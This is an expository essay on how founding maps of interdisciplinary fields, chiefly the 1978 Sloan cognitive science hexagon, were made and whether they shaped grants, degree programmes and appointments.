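# Founding maps of interdisciplinary sciences and their influence on training, hiring and self-understanding

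## What a founding field map is and how it could steer a field

The founders of a new interdisciplinary science often write a report or draw a diagram of what their field includes. In 1978 a group reporting to the Sloan Foundation, a US philanthropic funder, produced the best-known example, a hexagon of the disciplines that make up cognitive science. The hexagon links psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy, and textbooks still print it. It is harder to tell whether such a diagram can change who gets trained and hired.

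Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, recount that early cognitive scientists had hiring in mind. They expected new departments and programmes, led at first by faculty from the six disciplines, that would in time outgrow the disciplines their founders came from. Yet Goldrick (2025), in *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*, a set of slides for a Cognitive Science Society roundtable, still named training within single disciplines as the challenge facing the field. So although the map became famous, the training its admirers hoped for arrived only in part. The map may have had no effect, or it may have changed some universities a good deal and others hardly at all.

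### What a map divides

A field map is a text or diagram that sets out what a research field consists of and how its parts relate. It is a founding map if its makers produced it while setting up the field and later writers cite it as a statement of what the field is. Those citations take years to appear, so a founding map can be recognised only in retrospect.

Much of the argument about such maps depends on the difference between "interdisciplinary" and "multidisciplinary", which people often use interchangeably. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005), a US report on how universities and funders should support work across disciplines, uses "interdisciplinary" only for research that integrates methods, concepts or theories from two or more bodies of specialised knowledge to answer questions beyond the scope of any one of them. In multidisciplinary research,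 several disciplines address one subject and each makes a separate contribution, as when an archaeological project needs a geologist in a supporting role. When the work ends, the partners return to their own disciplines unchanged, whereas interdisciplinary partners may create a new field. The report also treats borrowing as a separate category, as when biologists adopted electron microscopy from physics so thoroughly that its origin became obscure.

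A list of disciplines could describe either kind of work. Bermúdez complains in *Cognitive Science*, a widely used textbook, that the hexagon shows which disciplines take part and which pairs have strong ties, but gives no sense of an enterprise that is more than their sum.

The hexagon divides a field into its contributing disciplines, the established disciplines that a map shows as sources of the new one. Other maps divide the object under study. Bermúdez reprints a diagram of the nervous system, adapted from a 1994 neurobiology textbook, that descends from behaviour through pathways, local circuits, neurons and synapses to membranes and molecules. The branches of neuroscience (cognitive, systems, cellular, molecular) correspond to these levels. The diagram of the Earth system that a NASA committee published in the 1980s also divides the object under study. A third kind of map divides the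 problems that a field ought to solve, and people usually call it a research agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is an example from AI safety, the research on preventing harm from AI systems.

How an administrator can use a map depends on whether it divides a field by discipline, by parts of the object studied or by problem. Disciplines have departments, budgets and doctoral programmes, so a dean can use the cognitive science hexagon to see which disciplines lack a professor. A map of the object is more useful to a research team, which can see which parts it has to connect, but few universities have departments for parts such as synapses. A funder can turn a list of problems almost directly into a call for proposals, though the list gives little help in deciding what first-year students should study. Bermúdez proposes replacing the hexagon with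 a three-dimensional space whose axes are the cognitive ability under study, the investigative technique and the level of organisation in the nervous system. He argues, plausibly, that this space represents present-day cognitive science better, but it would be much harder to use as a guide to hiring.

### Five channels

A diagram affects a field only when someone acts on it, which can happen through five main channels.

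| Channel | What people could do with a map | Evidence this would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Funders turn its categories into programmes and calls for proposals | Wording of calls, instructions to reviewers, lists of awards before and after |
| Degree requirements | Universities require courses in each of its parts | Dated course catalogues and syllabuses, student transcripts |
| Appointments | Departments create posts to fill its gaps | Job advertisements, contracts, the disciplines in which staff took their doctorates |
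| Accreditation | Outside bodies write its categories into their criteria | Successive versions of the criteria, programme changes before a review |
| Measurement | Analysts count publications, authors or citations under its headings | Coding schemes, and later decisions that cite the counts |

Accreditation is the formal approval of a degree programme by an outside body that checks it against written criteria. It should leave the best evidence of the five, since the criteria carry dates and programmes have to show they meet them. Appointments are the hardest to use as evidence. An advertisement for a joint appointment, a post shared between two departments or between a department and a programme, shows what a university wanted but seldom why, since the reasons tend to go unpublished. A degree catalogue falls in between, because a requirement on paper may still let students take nearly all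 their courses in one department.

A founding map can also steer a field through measurement, because it gives analysts a ready set of the categories they need before they can count. Núñez and colleagues used four indicators, two bibliometric (based on counts of publications, authors and citations) and two institutional, to test whether cognitive science had grown into a coherent interdisciplinary field, and concluded that it had not. A study of this design measures a field against its founders' plan, so a field that had abandoned the plan for good reasons could still score badly. People also act on such results. Goldrick cited this study, among others, as evidence that cognitive psychology is over-represented, and argued for a different kind of training.

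### Why influence is hard to show

A field may resemble a map drawn ten years earlier simply because the mapmakers were good observers. Bermúdez allows that the hexagon may have been an adequate picture of cognitive science at the end of the 1970s. If it was, a university that later hired along its lines could have been responding to the same facts as the mapmakers rather than to the map. A map's continued use is also only weak evidence that it steered the field. Gentner (2019) observes that the definition of cognitive science has stayed remarkably constant, and quotes the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, whose entry lists six disciplines matching the hexagon's. But in the same passage she remarks that the field's theories and methods have changed enormously.

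A common cause can also produce both the map and the field. The National Academy of Sciences report credits a 1983 workshop report with helping to launch the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, a research effort on global environmental change that some twenty years later involved about 10,000 scientists in 80 countries. But it also traces the programme to concern about how people were transforming the planet and to new tools such as computer simulation, remote sensing from space and cores drilled from ice and the ocean floor. These might well have produced a large programme without the workshop report. Similarly, if a foundation pays for a map and then for the field, its spending could explain both.

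The founding maps that people study come from fields that succeeded, because maps of fields that never formed drop out of the literature. A historian who starts from a thriving field and works back to its founding document will nearly always find one. Hambrick and Chen (2008), in *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, note that scholars have written numerous histories of the early days of academic fields but have generally not offered testable propositions about why those fields survived.

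Three tests help to show whether a map steered a field or only appeared to. One is whether the change came after the map. If departments were already hiring along the same lines, the map recorded an existing practice. This test is the easiest to apply but the weakest, because a common cause can produce the map first and the change later.

Explicit adoption, where the people making a decision use the map's own categories in a call for proposals, a job description or a set of criteria, is stronger evidence of influence. Slightly arbitrary categories provide the best evidence. Two committees might both arrive at "psychology" independently, but if both use the same unusual grouping under the same unusual name, one probably copied the other. Editors of old manuscripts use shared mistakes in the same way to work out which scribe copied from which. Even so, a department that already wanted to hire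 a linguist may cite a hexagon because it is convenient, so the citation alone doesn't show that the map influenced the decision.

The remaining test is to compare similar places that lacked the map and see whether they developed differently. Only this test bears directly on what would have happened otherwise, and it is the hardest to carry out. Famous maps spread so widely that few places are unaffected by them, and universities that adopt a map early are likely to differ from the rest in money and ambition. Where a case passes the tests of timing and adoption but offers no comparison, it is reasonable to conclude that the change came about through the map but may not have required it.

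### What three theories predict

If founding maps do steer fields, three papers in the sociology of science give some idea of how. None of them is about founding maps, so the predictions below extend their arguments.

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross set out the broadest of the three in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005). They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the dominant ideas. It is more likely to succeed when it can get resources such as jobs and funding, when it has access to places where members meet potential recruits (laboratories, conferences, departments), and when its members frame its ideas in ways that address the concerns of people already in the field.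 Frickel and Gross expect many movements to begin with the announcement of a bold new programme, as Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller (2025) point out in *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, which applies the theory to a dispute in evolutionary biology. A movement ends either by disappearing or by becoming an established school of thought, subfield or discipline.

A founding map fits as that announcement and as part of the framing. On this account, a clear and accurate map should fail if its backers cannot offer posts and money, while a patched-together one may do well if senior people sign it and a funder backs it. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Frickel made the general point that winning ideas are those whose champions organise support for them. He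 also warned that case studies do not generalise by themselves and asked for explicit comparisons.

Daniel Little pointed out a gap in this theory in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a 2014 essay on the blog Understanding Society. He objected that Frickel and Gross list conditions that favour a movement but say little about how particular institutions and sources of funding bring one about. The five channels are an attempt to fill in that step for founding maps.

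A second line of thought concerns boundaries. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to distinguish it from something else. He expected boundary-work when a profession wants to expand into a rival's territory, monopolise authority and resources, or protect its autonomy. His first case is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and lecturer who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, but as abstract and pure when contrasting it with engineering.

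Gieryn's second case shows what people can lose when their work is excluded from science. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists argued that phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, was not a science. George Combe, its leading advocate there, failed to get the university's chair of logic, and phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts. Some phrenological ideas still became part of physiological psychology, although the phrenologists themselves remained outside the field.

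Gieryn's idea of boundary-work suggests looking at what the makers of a founding map left out and which audience they had in mind. The same people should draw different maps for a funder and for a rival department. A map may also include a discipline's ideas even if the people who use the map never hire from that discipline. Near the end of his paper, Gieryn says that boundary-work also operates between disciplines within science, but he only asserts this in a sentence, and his three cases all concern the boundary between science and non-science.

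Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, asked how people with different aims manage to work together. They studied the early decades of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology, where the director, Joseph Grinnell, depended on amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and a wealthy patron. These groups did not share a theory, and Star and Griesemer argued that they didn't need to, because people can cooperate without consensus. They shared boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way yet stable enough for all of them to recognise. One was the outline of California, which collectors filled with trails and campsites and biologists filled with shaded ecological zones.

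Of the four types of boundary object that Star and Griesemer describe, the "ideal type" is closest to a field map. It is a diagram, atlas or other description that matches no single case accurately, a "good enough" road map that people can adapt because it is vague. If founding maps work this way, many groups should adopt one and continue to disagree, each reading its own discipline into it. Wide adoption would then go together with little agreement on what students should learn, a multidisciplinary result. In Gieryn's theory, by contrast, a boundary works by keeping rivals out, which a map that offends nobody would do poorly.

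Another of their types, the standardised form, suggests when a map might have more influence. Grinnell gave his collectors a form to fill in for each animal and strict rules for labelling and field notes. The rules governed how to collect but left the collectors free to believe what they liked about evolution. When Star and Griesemer wrote, field manuals for a Berkeley zoology course still resembled his handouts of 1913. By analogy, a map should change teaching more once somebody has written its categories into accreditation criteria than while it remains a figure in a textbook, because a department has to meet the criteria but can interpret the figure however it likes.

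## How the 1978 cognitive science report and its hexagon were made

The hexagon comes from a report written for a funder. The psychologist George Miller, best known for his work on the limits of short-term memory, did the most to decide what the report included. Miller (2003) told the story a quarter of a century later in *The cognitive revolution*, which he describes as a personal account with nothing approaching a historian's scholarship behind it. The other main account is by Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard's school of education, who published a history of the field, *The Mind's New Science*, in 1985. For the relevant chapter, titled *Las primeras décadas de la ciencia cognitiva* in the Spanish edition, Gardner (1987) drew on the Sloan Foundation's published documents and information from its officers.

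Neither Miller nor Gardner was a neutral source, since Miller helped to edit the report and the Foundation supported Gardner's book. A 1987 review in *Philosophia* judged the book extremely successful as popularisation but less successful as serious history of science.

### The Foundation looks for its next field

From time to time the Foundation put a large sum into one field for a few years, hoping to produce a significant advance. In the early 1970s it chose neuroscience, then a collection of disciplines that included neuropsychology, neurophysiology, neuroanatomy and neurochemistry. Its grants encouraged researchers from these disciplines to compare their concepts and look for common ground. Miller calls the programme highly successful. According to Gardner, the Foundation then wanted to invest a comparable amount in a similar field, preferably a scientific one.

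Two of the Foundation's vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, thought the next step was to bridge the gap between brain and mind. They chose the name "cognitive science" for this, which researchers in La Jolla, California, already used. People at Harvard said "cognitive studies", and people at Carnegie Mellon said "information-processing psychology". Miller remarks that the name didn't really matter until the Foundation became interested in 1976.

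According to Gardner, the Foundation was considering such a programme before the end of 1975 and met with leading researchers the following year. Nearly everyone it invited attended, some after rearranging their schedules, and Gardner suspects they knew funding was coming. A few criticised the new movement, but most, who clearly stood to benefit, called it promising and asked for flexible support for research and training. The Foundation's officers conceded that cognitive science was less mature than neuroscience had been when they began supporting it, but concluded that several areas were converging and that their researchers needed to communicate better.

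Miller heard about the plans in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a Foundation staff member. As Miller recalls, Klivington had talked to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI), and to others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and was thinking of recommending that the Foundation invest in AI. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own description, that the money would then be spent on computers, and that AI was only one part of a much larger movement. The Foundation welcomed this because it was sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment. Miller told the Foundation that the movement involved at least six disciplines: psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, computer science, anthropology and philosophy.

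The hexagon's six corners therefore began as an argument for spreading grants more widely. Miller also had intellectual reasons for grouping these disciplines. He dates the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. That day, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic, Noam Chomsky set out his new theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about short-term memory. Miller left convinced that experimental psychology, theoretical linguistics and the computer simulation of cognitive processes were pieces of a larger whole.

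But that conviction covered only three of the six disciplines, and other founders defined the field just as narrowly. Allan Collins, who helped start the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977, recalled that he and his colleagues thought AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues (quoted in Gentner, 2019, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*). Miller's case to the Foundation included all six disciplines.

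It is less clear how much his lobbying changed. By Miller's own dates, the Foundation had chosen the name "cognitive science" a year before he heard of its plans, and Gardner quotes a 1976 Foundation document that already refers to the cognitive sciences in the plural. Miller therefore didn't have to persuade the Foundation that the field was larger than AI. He probably helped to stop it from putting the money into AI alone, and he may have supplied the particular list of six.

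### One meeting in Kansas City

The Foundation accepted Miller's argument and assembled a committee to summarise the state of cognitive science and recommend what to do. Gardner counts about a dozen leading scholars as authors and another dozen as advisers. They met once, in Kansas City. According to Miller, they soon found that everyone knew their own field and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, experts in one discipline grew unwilling to make any judgement about another. In the end each summarised their own field, and the three editors, Samuel Jay Keyser, Edward Walker and Miller, "patched together" a report.

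The committee had thus worked in a multidisciplinary way, with separate contributions on a common subject. Bermúdez finds Miller's story disarming and says that reports may well get written this way, but he considers it a poor model for an interdisciplinary enterprise.

Each line between two disciplines in the report's only figure required someone to judge that the research connecting them was well established. The experts had declined to judge any field but their own, and Miller doesn't say who made these decisions. The editors are the most likely candidates. If they did, the most copied part of the report reflects the views of three people more than those of the committee.

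The two accounts differ on whether the report came before the funding. In Miller's account, the committee submitted its report, a second committee of experts reviewed it, and the Foundation accepted it and began a programme of university grants. Gardner describes the decision to spend up to $15 million over five to seven years directly after the 1976 meetings, and turns to the report only later. If his order is right, the report cannot have persuaded the Foundation to enter the field, although it could still have influenced how the Foundation spent the money.

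### How to read the lines

The six disciplines in the 1978 figure could form 15 pairs, and the figure draws lines for 11 of them. A hexagon has only six sides, so at least five of the lines cross the interior, and the drawing is a network with its points arranged in a ring.

Miller explains that each line stood for an area of interdisciplinary inquiry that was well defined in 1978 and used the tools of both disciplines. He gives four examples:

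| Disciplines joined | Area of inquiry |
|---|---|
| Computer science and neuroscience | Cybernetics, which used concepts from computer science to model brain functions |
| Computer science and linguistics | Computational linguistics |
| Linguistics and psychology | Psycholinguistics |
| Anthropology and neuroscience | Studies of the evolution of the brain |

On this reading, the hexagon recorded research already under way and included no advice about the four pairs of disciplines without a line. Two disciplines might have had little to offer each other, or nobody might have started work linking them. A funder could as easily conclude that the gaps needed money as that the established links deserved it. By 2003 Miller believed that the original 11 links had grown much stronger and that respectable research could fill all 15, which would mean the gaps were not lasting barriers.

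The lines also covered different kinds of relationships. Miller described cybernetics as using concepts from one discipline to help model what another had found, which is close to what the National Academies later classed as borrowing. Linguists and psychologists both study language but, as Bermúdez explains, linguists build abstract models of what a speaker knows, while psychologists look for the mechanisms that let people speak and understand. A line shows that two disciplines are connected, but not whether they have combined their methods.

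Lines between pairs also cannot represent work that needs three or more disciplines at once. Gardner recounts that the committee's own report used the naming of colours in different cultures to illustrate how several disciplines combine their insights. In the hexagon, three disciplines working together on colour would appear as a triangle, but so would three unrelated projects that each involved two of those disciplines.

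### What the equal corners hid

The drawing gives all six disciplines the same standing, but Miller regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central and the other three as peripheral. His central disciplines match the three lines of work that had impressed him at the 1956 symposium. Gentner describes a similar balance in the early Cognitive Science Society, where AI, psychology and linguistics formed the core and philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology played smaller roles. Anyone who used the hexagon to share out posts would have given anthropology as many as psychology, which neither Miller's nor Gentner's account supports.

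From Gieryn's work on boundaries, one would expect a map drawn for a funder to differ from its makers' private view. Showing the six fields as equals in a ring suited a foundation worried about seeming to favour one university and its speciality. But Miller doesn't give this as the reason for the layout, and a ring is also the obvious way to arrange six names on a page.

The place of neuroscience is especially odd. The Foundation wanted to get from the brain to the mind, yet Miller put the study of the brain at the edge of the field. Bermúdez adds that the committee treated neuroscience as a single discipline on a par with psychology or anthropology, although it is highly interdisciplinary. The Foundation had good reason to know this, because it had recently paid neuroscientists to find common ground among themselves. Neuroscience, the product of that programme, then became a contributing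 discipline in the next one. Computer science was also a young discipline, since Miller describes both as coming into existence in the 1950s.

Miller called the division into six disciplines "institutionally convenient but intellectually awkward". He explained that each discipline had inherited its own way of looking at cognition by historical accident, and that researchers in each had advanced far enough to see that some of their problems depended on problems traditionally assigned to another. The hexagon keeps those inherited divisions as its corners, which is a weakness in a theory of the mind but convenient for universities organised along the same lines.

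### Two versions of the figure

Bermúdez prints a hexagon adapted from Gardner's 1985 book, and it differs from the one in Miller's article.

| Feature | Miller's version | Version adapted from Gardner |
|---|---|---|
| Computing corner | Computer science | Artificial intelligence |
| Unbroken line | An existing area of inquiry that uses the tools of both disciplines | A strong tie |
| Broken line | Miller explains only one kind of line | A weak tie |

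The key to Gardner's figure distinguishes strong ties from weak ones, but in the accompanying text he writes that the two kinds of line separate connections that already existed from those that researchers had not yet made but might make in future. A weak tie already exists, whereas a connection not yet made is a suggestion for future work. On the second reading, the hexagon is partly a plan, and a funder could use its broken lines as a list of places to invest.

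Gardner attributes both kinds of line to the committee. Miller is the better source on the 1978 drawing, because he edited the report and presents his figure as a reproduction of the original. But Gentner also describes strong and weak interactions and cites page 37 of the report, so the question isn't quite settled.

One of the weaker connections has since grown into a subdiscipline. Bermúdez gives the example of philosophers who work closely with neuroscience and call themselves neurophilosophers, after the title of a 1986 book by Patricia Churchland. If Gardner's broken lines stand for connections that nobody had yet made, philosophy and neuroscience were probably one of the four pairs with no line between them in Miller's version.

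People later relabelled the hexagon's computing corner from "computer science" to "artificial intelligence". Manera and Tirassa (2010), citing the 1978 report, list computer science among the founding disciplines and add that it was "later to become artificial intelligence". Taken literally this is wrong, since researchers had already held a conference on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in 1956, but it does reflect the change of label. The change mattered because a university filling a corner called "computer science" could look to its whole computer science department, while "artificial intelligence" referred to a particular group of researchers with their own view of their work.

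Such variants could spread because nobody published the report, and many readers knew the figure only from other people's books. Scholars do not agree on how to cite the report. Miller puts Keyser's name first, Gentner puts Miller's first, and others credit the Foundation.

The differences help show who copied whom. If the hexagon in a textbook or course has an "artificial intelligence" corner and broken lines, that suggests it was taken from Gardner, directly or indirectly. Some of the influence attributed to the Sloan committee may therefore have come from Gardner's popular history, published seven years after the committee's report.

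### The definition and whom it favoured

Besides producing the figure, the committee stated in one sentence what united the field. A common research objective had brought it into existence, which was "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and their "structural and functional representation in the brain" (p. 6 of the report, quoted by Gentner). In other words, researchers were to find out how the mind holds information about the world, what operations it performs on that information, and how the brain makes both possible.

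The wording suits some of the six disciplines much better than others. Gardner explains that cognitive scientists work at a level of symbols, rules and images that lies between the mind's input and output. They keep this level separate from both nerve cells and cultural influences. Most psychologists, linguists and computer scientists took this level on faith, while neuroscientists as a group were the least enthusiastic about it.

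Gardner even suggests that a discipline's closeness to cognitive science can be measured by its closeness to computers. AI comes first by this standard. Psychologists and linguists had some reservations but rarely pressed them. Many neuroscientists expected to find answers by studying the brain directly, without a computer model. Many anthropologists thought that human thought depended mainly on historical and cultural forces outside the head, and philosophers ranged from intense enthusiasm to fierce scepticism. This order closely matches Miller's division between central and peripheral disciplines, so the definition implied a ranking that the hexagon did not show.

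Neuroscience at least has its own clause, though a subordinate one. The committee's sentence puts the capacities of the mind first and how the brain embodies them second, so psychologists and linguists could describe a capacity and leave its physical basis for later. Gardner reports that most cognitive scientists had until recently preferred to work this way, partly because detailed knowledge of the nervous system was lacking and partly to protect the legitimacy of their own level of explanation.

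Anthropology fares worst under the definition, which makes no reference to culture. In practice, according to Gardner, cognitive scientists set aside emotion, context, culture and history as far as they could. Anthropologists working as cognitive scientists did the same. Gardner allows that this may have been a practical choice, since a science that tried to explain everything at once would explain nothing. Even so, anthropologists had a full corner of the hexagon on condition that they set aside much of their usual subject matter.

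Early cognitive scientists assumed that mental representations were made of symbols. In the 1980s the connectionists challenged them with models of thought built from artificial neural networks. Gentner recalls scathing dismissals on both sides, but the journal published the connectionists' papers, and the field ended up with a broader idea of what a representation could be. The definition did not have to change, because it had committed researchers to the terms "representation" and "computation" without specifying what form either had to take.

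*Stabilizing cognition*, a *Theory & Psychology* article about the Sloan report, gives a more general account of this flexibility. It argues that cognition became institutionalised only by oscillating between convergence and multiplicity. The report fits that description fairly well. Its common objective provided the convergence, and its separate summaries by discipline let each group continue to understand that objective differently.

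### A hostile reception

Gardner writes that the scientific community's reaction to the report was clearly adverse, and that so many people virulently opposed it that it never appeared in print, although it was meant to. He himself considered it a serious attempt to survey the main lines of research and set out the field's basic assumptions.

Gardner's explanation is that each reader approached the report from a particular discipline and research programme. The authors had tried to be reasonably ecumenical, but they made most people feel that their own work was undervalued. Cognitive scientists also had not agreed on a set of assumptions or methods, so they tended to project their favourite approach onto the whole field. Gardner concludes that in 1978 it was probably impossible to write a document that would please them all.

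His explanation is hard to check because he names no critics in this passage and quotes none of their objections, but it is plausible given how the committee worked. When a report is assembled from one summary per discipline, readers are likely to turn to the summary of their own discipline and look for what its author left out. Miller mentions only the favourable outcome of the Foundation's review, not the hostility. The two accounts are compatible, because the Foundation could accept a report that most researchers would have rejected.

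Readers approached the report from their own disciplines and came away offended. This fits poorly with the idea, suggested by Star and Griesemer's theory of boundary objects, that vague maps succeed by letting everyone read their own discipline into them. The hexagon fared much better than the text and outlived it, possibly because a corner marked "linguistics" lets all linguists imagine their own kind of linguistics there, while a chapter on linguistics has to give some schools more space than others.

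John McCarthy, a founder of AI along with Minsky, made a more specific complaint. His *Review of "The Mind's New Science" by Howard Gardner* (1986) responds to Gardner's book, not the Sloan report, but the book presented essentially the same six disciplines. McCarthy objected mainly that Gardner did not give AI enough autonomy. McCarthy thought AI has a mathematical core, the study of the relations between a goal-seeking system and the world in which it acts. He was particularly interested in how a world's characteristics determine which strategies will achieve goals in it. He argued that much of this holds equally for people, dogs, Martians and computer programs.

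A maze with one-way doors illustrates McCarthy's point. A wrong turn there may be impossible to undo, so it helps to gather information before moving. This is true for any creature or machine in the maze, and we can work it out without knowing anything about its brain. McCarthy added that the nature of our actual world matters more fundamentally because it affects whether the information needed to achieve goals is available.

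If he was right, an important part of AI falls outside the 1978 definition, which concerns only the mind and the brain. That part would also be most closely connected with mathematics, which has no corner in the hexagon. Gardner had described the computer mainly as a means of understanding people. In Gardner's account, it proved that a physical thing could reason and pursue goals, served as a model of thought, and helped researchers analyse their data.

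Gardner had hardly belittled AI, since he reported that many people considered it the central discipline of cognitive science and the one most likely to make the others superfluous. But McCarthy was defending AI's independence, because a discipline can be central to a field and still have a subject of its own. He was in effect disputing the argument Miller had made to the Foundation in 1977, when he described AI as merely part of a much larger movement.

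## How grants, degree programmes and joint posts carried the hexagon into universities

In April 1978, while the Sloan Foundation was still planning its programme, McCarthy wrote to Robert Marston, president of the University of Florida, about what the Foundation might do for the study of cognition. The letter survives in SAILDART (1978), an archive of computer files from Stanford's AI laboratory. McCarthy understood that the Foundation planned only a temporary effort, and thought that three-year postdoctoral fellowships would suit it best. He thought fellowships would also keep the Foundation out of the quarrel between AI researchers and Chomsky's followers, since young scientists could "vote with their feet". He added that endowed professorships were "not very exciting to a foundation" but gave a field a solid basis.

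A fellow leaves after three years, but a professor may teach for thirty and help choose the next professor.

### Where the Sloan money went

The Foundation's grants, which Gardner put at up to $15 million in all, went to several universities. Miller recalls one condition, that the universities use the funds to promote communication between disciplines. Seminars, colloquia and symposia flourished for some years, and many scholars became familiar with work outside their own discipline and tolerant of it. A university could meet the condition by holding such events, without changing a degree requirement or hiring anyone permanently.

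The condition about communication probably did not come from the hexagon. The Foundation's officers had wanted better communication since their 1976 meetings, and the condition did not specify which disciplines should take part.

The use of the money is easiest to follow at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who had done fieldwork in Papua New Guinea, held a Sloan postdoctoral fellowship there from 1978 to 1980. On a UCSD page about his awards, he writes that the programme "is where I became a cognitive scientist". The psychologists Donald Norman and David Rumelhart ran it, and its other members included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the linguist Leonard Talmy and the psychologist James Anderson. This one group of young researchers thus included four of the hexagon's six disciplines.

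The same university's grant also led to a 1979 conference in La Jolla, which its organisers announced as the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. Abrahamsen and Bechtel add in *History and core themes*, a chapter on the field's development, that the Society took over the journal *Cognitive Science* the following year. Hutchins's fellowship began in 1978, so the Foundation was already paying for cognitive science in San Diego in the year of the committee's report. This makes Gardner's order of events, in which the decision to spend came before the report, somewhat more likely.

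One of the smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga, then at Cornell Medical School. Miller credits it with enabling Gazzaniga to start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain carries out mental processes such as memory and language. But Abrahamsen and Bechtel trace the field to the 1980s, when neuroscience and information-processing psychology came together, helped by new technology such as positron emission tomography (PET), which let researchers follow blood flow in the brain while people performed mental tasks. Scanners would probably have brought psychologists and neuroscientists together without the grant, though it may have affected who began first.

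The Foundation supported teaching more directly by funding three meetings about how to teach the subject. The hosts were Hampshire College, Vassar College and the University of Rochester. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993) mentions them alongside the large grants for research centres. Vassar and Hampshire, as small liberal arts colleges, could hardly have competed for those grants.

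Gardner gives the programme's length as five to seven years, so it would have ended by the mid-1980s. Miller regrets that the Foundation did not follow up, and he reports that some veterans of the programme doubt that it succeeded or that it left behind a single field called cognitive science.

### Strength that came before the map

By 1978 several of the places that became known for cognitive science had been working on it for a decade or more. Miller and the psychologist Jerome Bruner opened Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in 1960 with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation. By Miller's account, Bruner's group had been calling itself the Cognition Project, so they turned the project into a centre. The historical essay *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?* describes the grant as unrestricted and says that the founders at first made no effort to set up a new discipline and stayed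 attached to the ones they had come from.

George Mandler became the first chair of psychology at UC San Diego in 1965 and hired three young cognitive psychologists, Norman, Rumelhart and Peter Lindsay. The university's press release *UCSD's new Center for Human Information Processing begins operating* (1969) announced a federal grant of $91,000 for the first year of a planned five-year programme. Mandler directed the centre, which was to serve as the psychology department's basic research arm.

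Universities had also begun teaching cognitive science. Stillings dates the first formal programmes to about 1970 and gives the University of Chicago and Hampshire College as examples. According to the University of Edinburgh's page for applicants, *Why study Cognitive Science at Edinburgh?*, the disciplines came together there in the 1960s. The journal *Cognitive Science* started in 1977. Joint posts already existed in the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Roger Schank held one in linguistics and computer science at Stanford.

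At San Diego, at least, the Foundation funded a group that was already strong. Norman and Rumelhart had been building it up for more than ten years when the Foundation began to pay for fellows there.

The grants may still have changed what strong groups did. In the journal's first volume, computer scientists wrote eight articles, psychologists wrote six, and the two groups wrote one together. A foundation that backed only the most active researchers would have funded two of the six disciplines. By contrast, UC San Diego's *Department History* describes how philosophers, linguists, psychologists, computer scientists, anthropologists, sociologists and neuroscientists discovered common questions in the decade after 1979. That list covers all six corners of the hexagon, but it also includes sociology, which a university following the diagram would have had no reason to add. San Diego's expansion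 is at least as consistent with a general grant requirement to talk to other disciplines as with the map.

### One course from each department

The best evidence of which courses students took comes from the 1993 workshop that Stillings chaired for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science. An earlier NSF workshop, in 1991, gave highest priority to enlarging the "working corps" of interdisciplinary cognitive scientists and suggested a study of undergraduate courses. The organisers of the 1993 workshop invited 18 academics and eight officials from the NSF and other agencies to Washington for 21–23 May. They also sent an open-ended questionnaire to 15 programmes.

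Existing lists contained more than 40 undergraduate programmes in the United States. Some were full departments, and others were little more than a catalogue entry maintained by a few professors. Most required at least one course in each of several areas, which were often the traditional disciplines. Stillings gives the example of a programme with one course each in psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy and neuroscience.

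He attributes the pattern to the field's origins and to teachers' strong belief that a cognitive scientist should know how people in several disciplines think. He adds that programmes had little money to design new courses, and that the traditional departments wanted to preserve their enrolments.

The last two reasons would have produced much the same requirements without any map. If five departments must approve a new degree and none has money for new teaching, the obvious compromise is to require a course from each. Anthropology is also missing from Stillings's illustration and from his list of the disciplines the field draws on, which has biology in place of neuroscience. A programme that had copied the hexagon should have had six areas. The match on the other five is weak evidence of copying, because almost anyone describing the field would name them.

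Under this arrangement, students had to combine the material themselves. Someone interested in language might take syntax in the linguistics department, psycholinguistics in psychology and natural language processing in computer science. Stillings thought that a course of one or two terms could combine much of this material and still have time for philosophy and neural networks. Few programmes had had the money to develop such courses beyond the introductory level.

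Methods courses crowded the timetable further. Programmes wanted students to learn skills including experimental design, statistics, programming, logic and calculus, which could have taken up seven or eight courses, well over half of a major. Most programmes therefore let one course count towards two requirements, so that cognitive psychology with a laboratory might satisfy both the psychology and the experimental requirement. Others let students choose between logic and programming, on the theory that either would teach what a formal system is.

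Programmes usually added an introductory course of their own at the start of the degree, and often a seminar or research project for final-year students. Professors in graduate schools sometimes complained that students from these programmes knew a little about everything and nothing in depth. Graduates of traditional departments had depth but had missed much that a cognitive scientist should know.

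Low enrolment made it harder to justify anything more ambitious. Typical programmes attracted 1% or 2% of each class, which at colleges with fewer than 2,000 students meant four or five majors a year, and in some years none. These figures are impressions from the workshop and the questionnaires, since nobody was tracking enrolments nationally.

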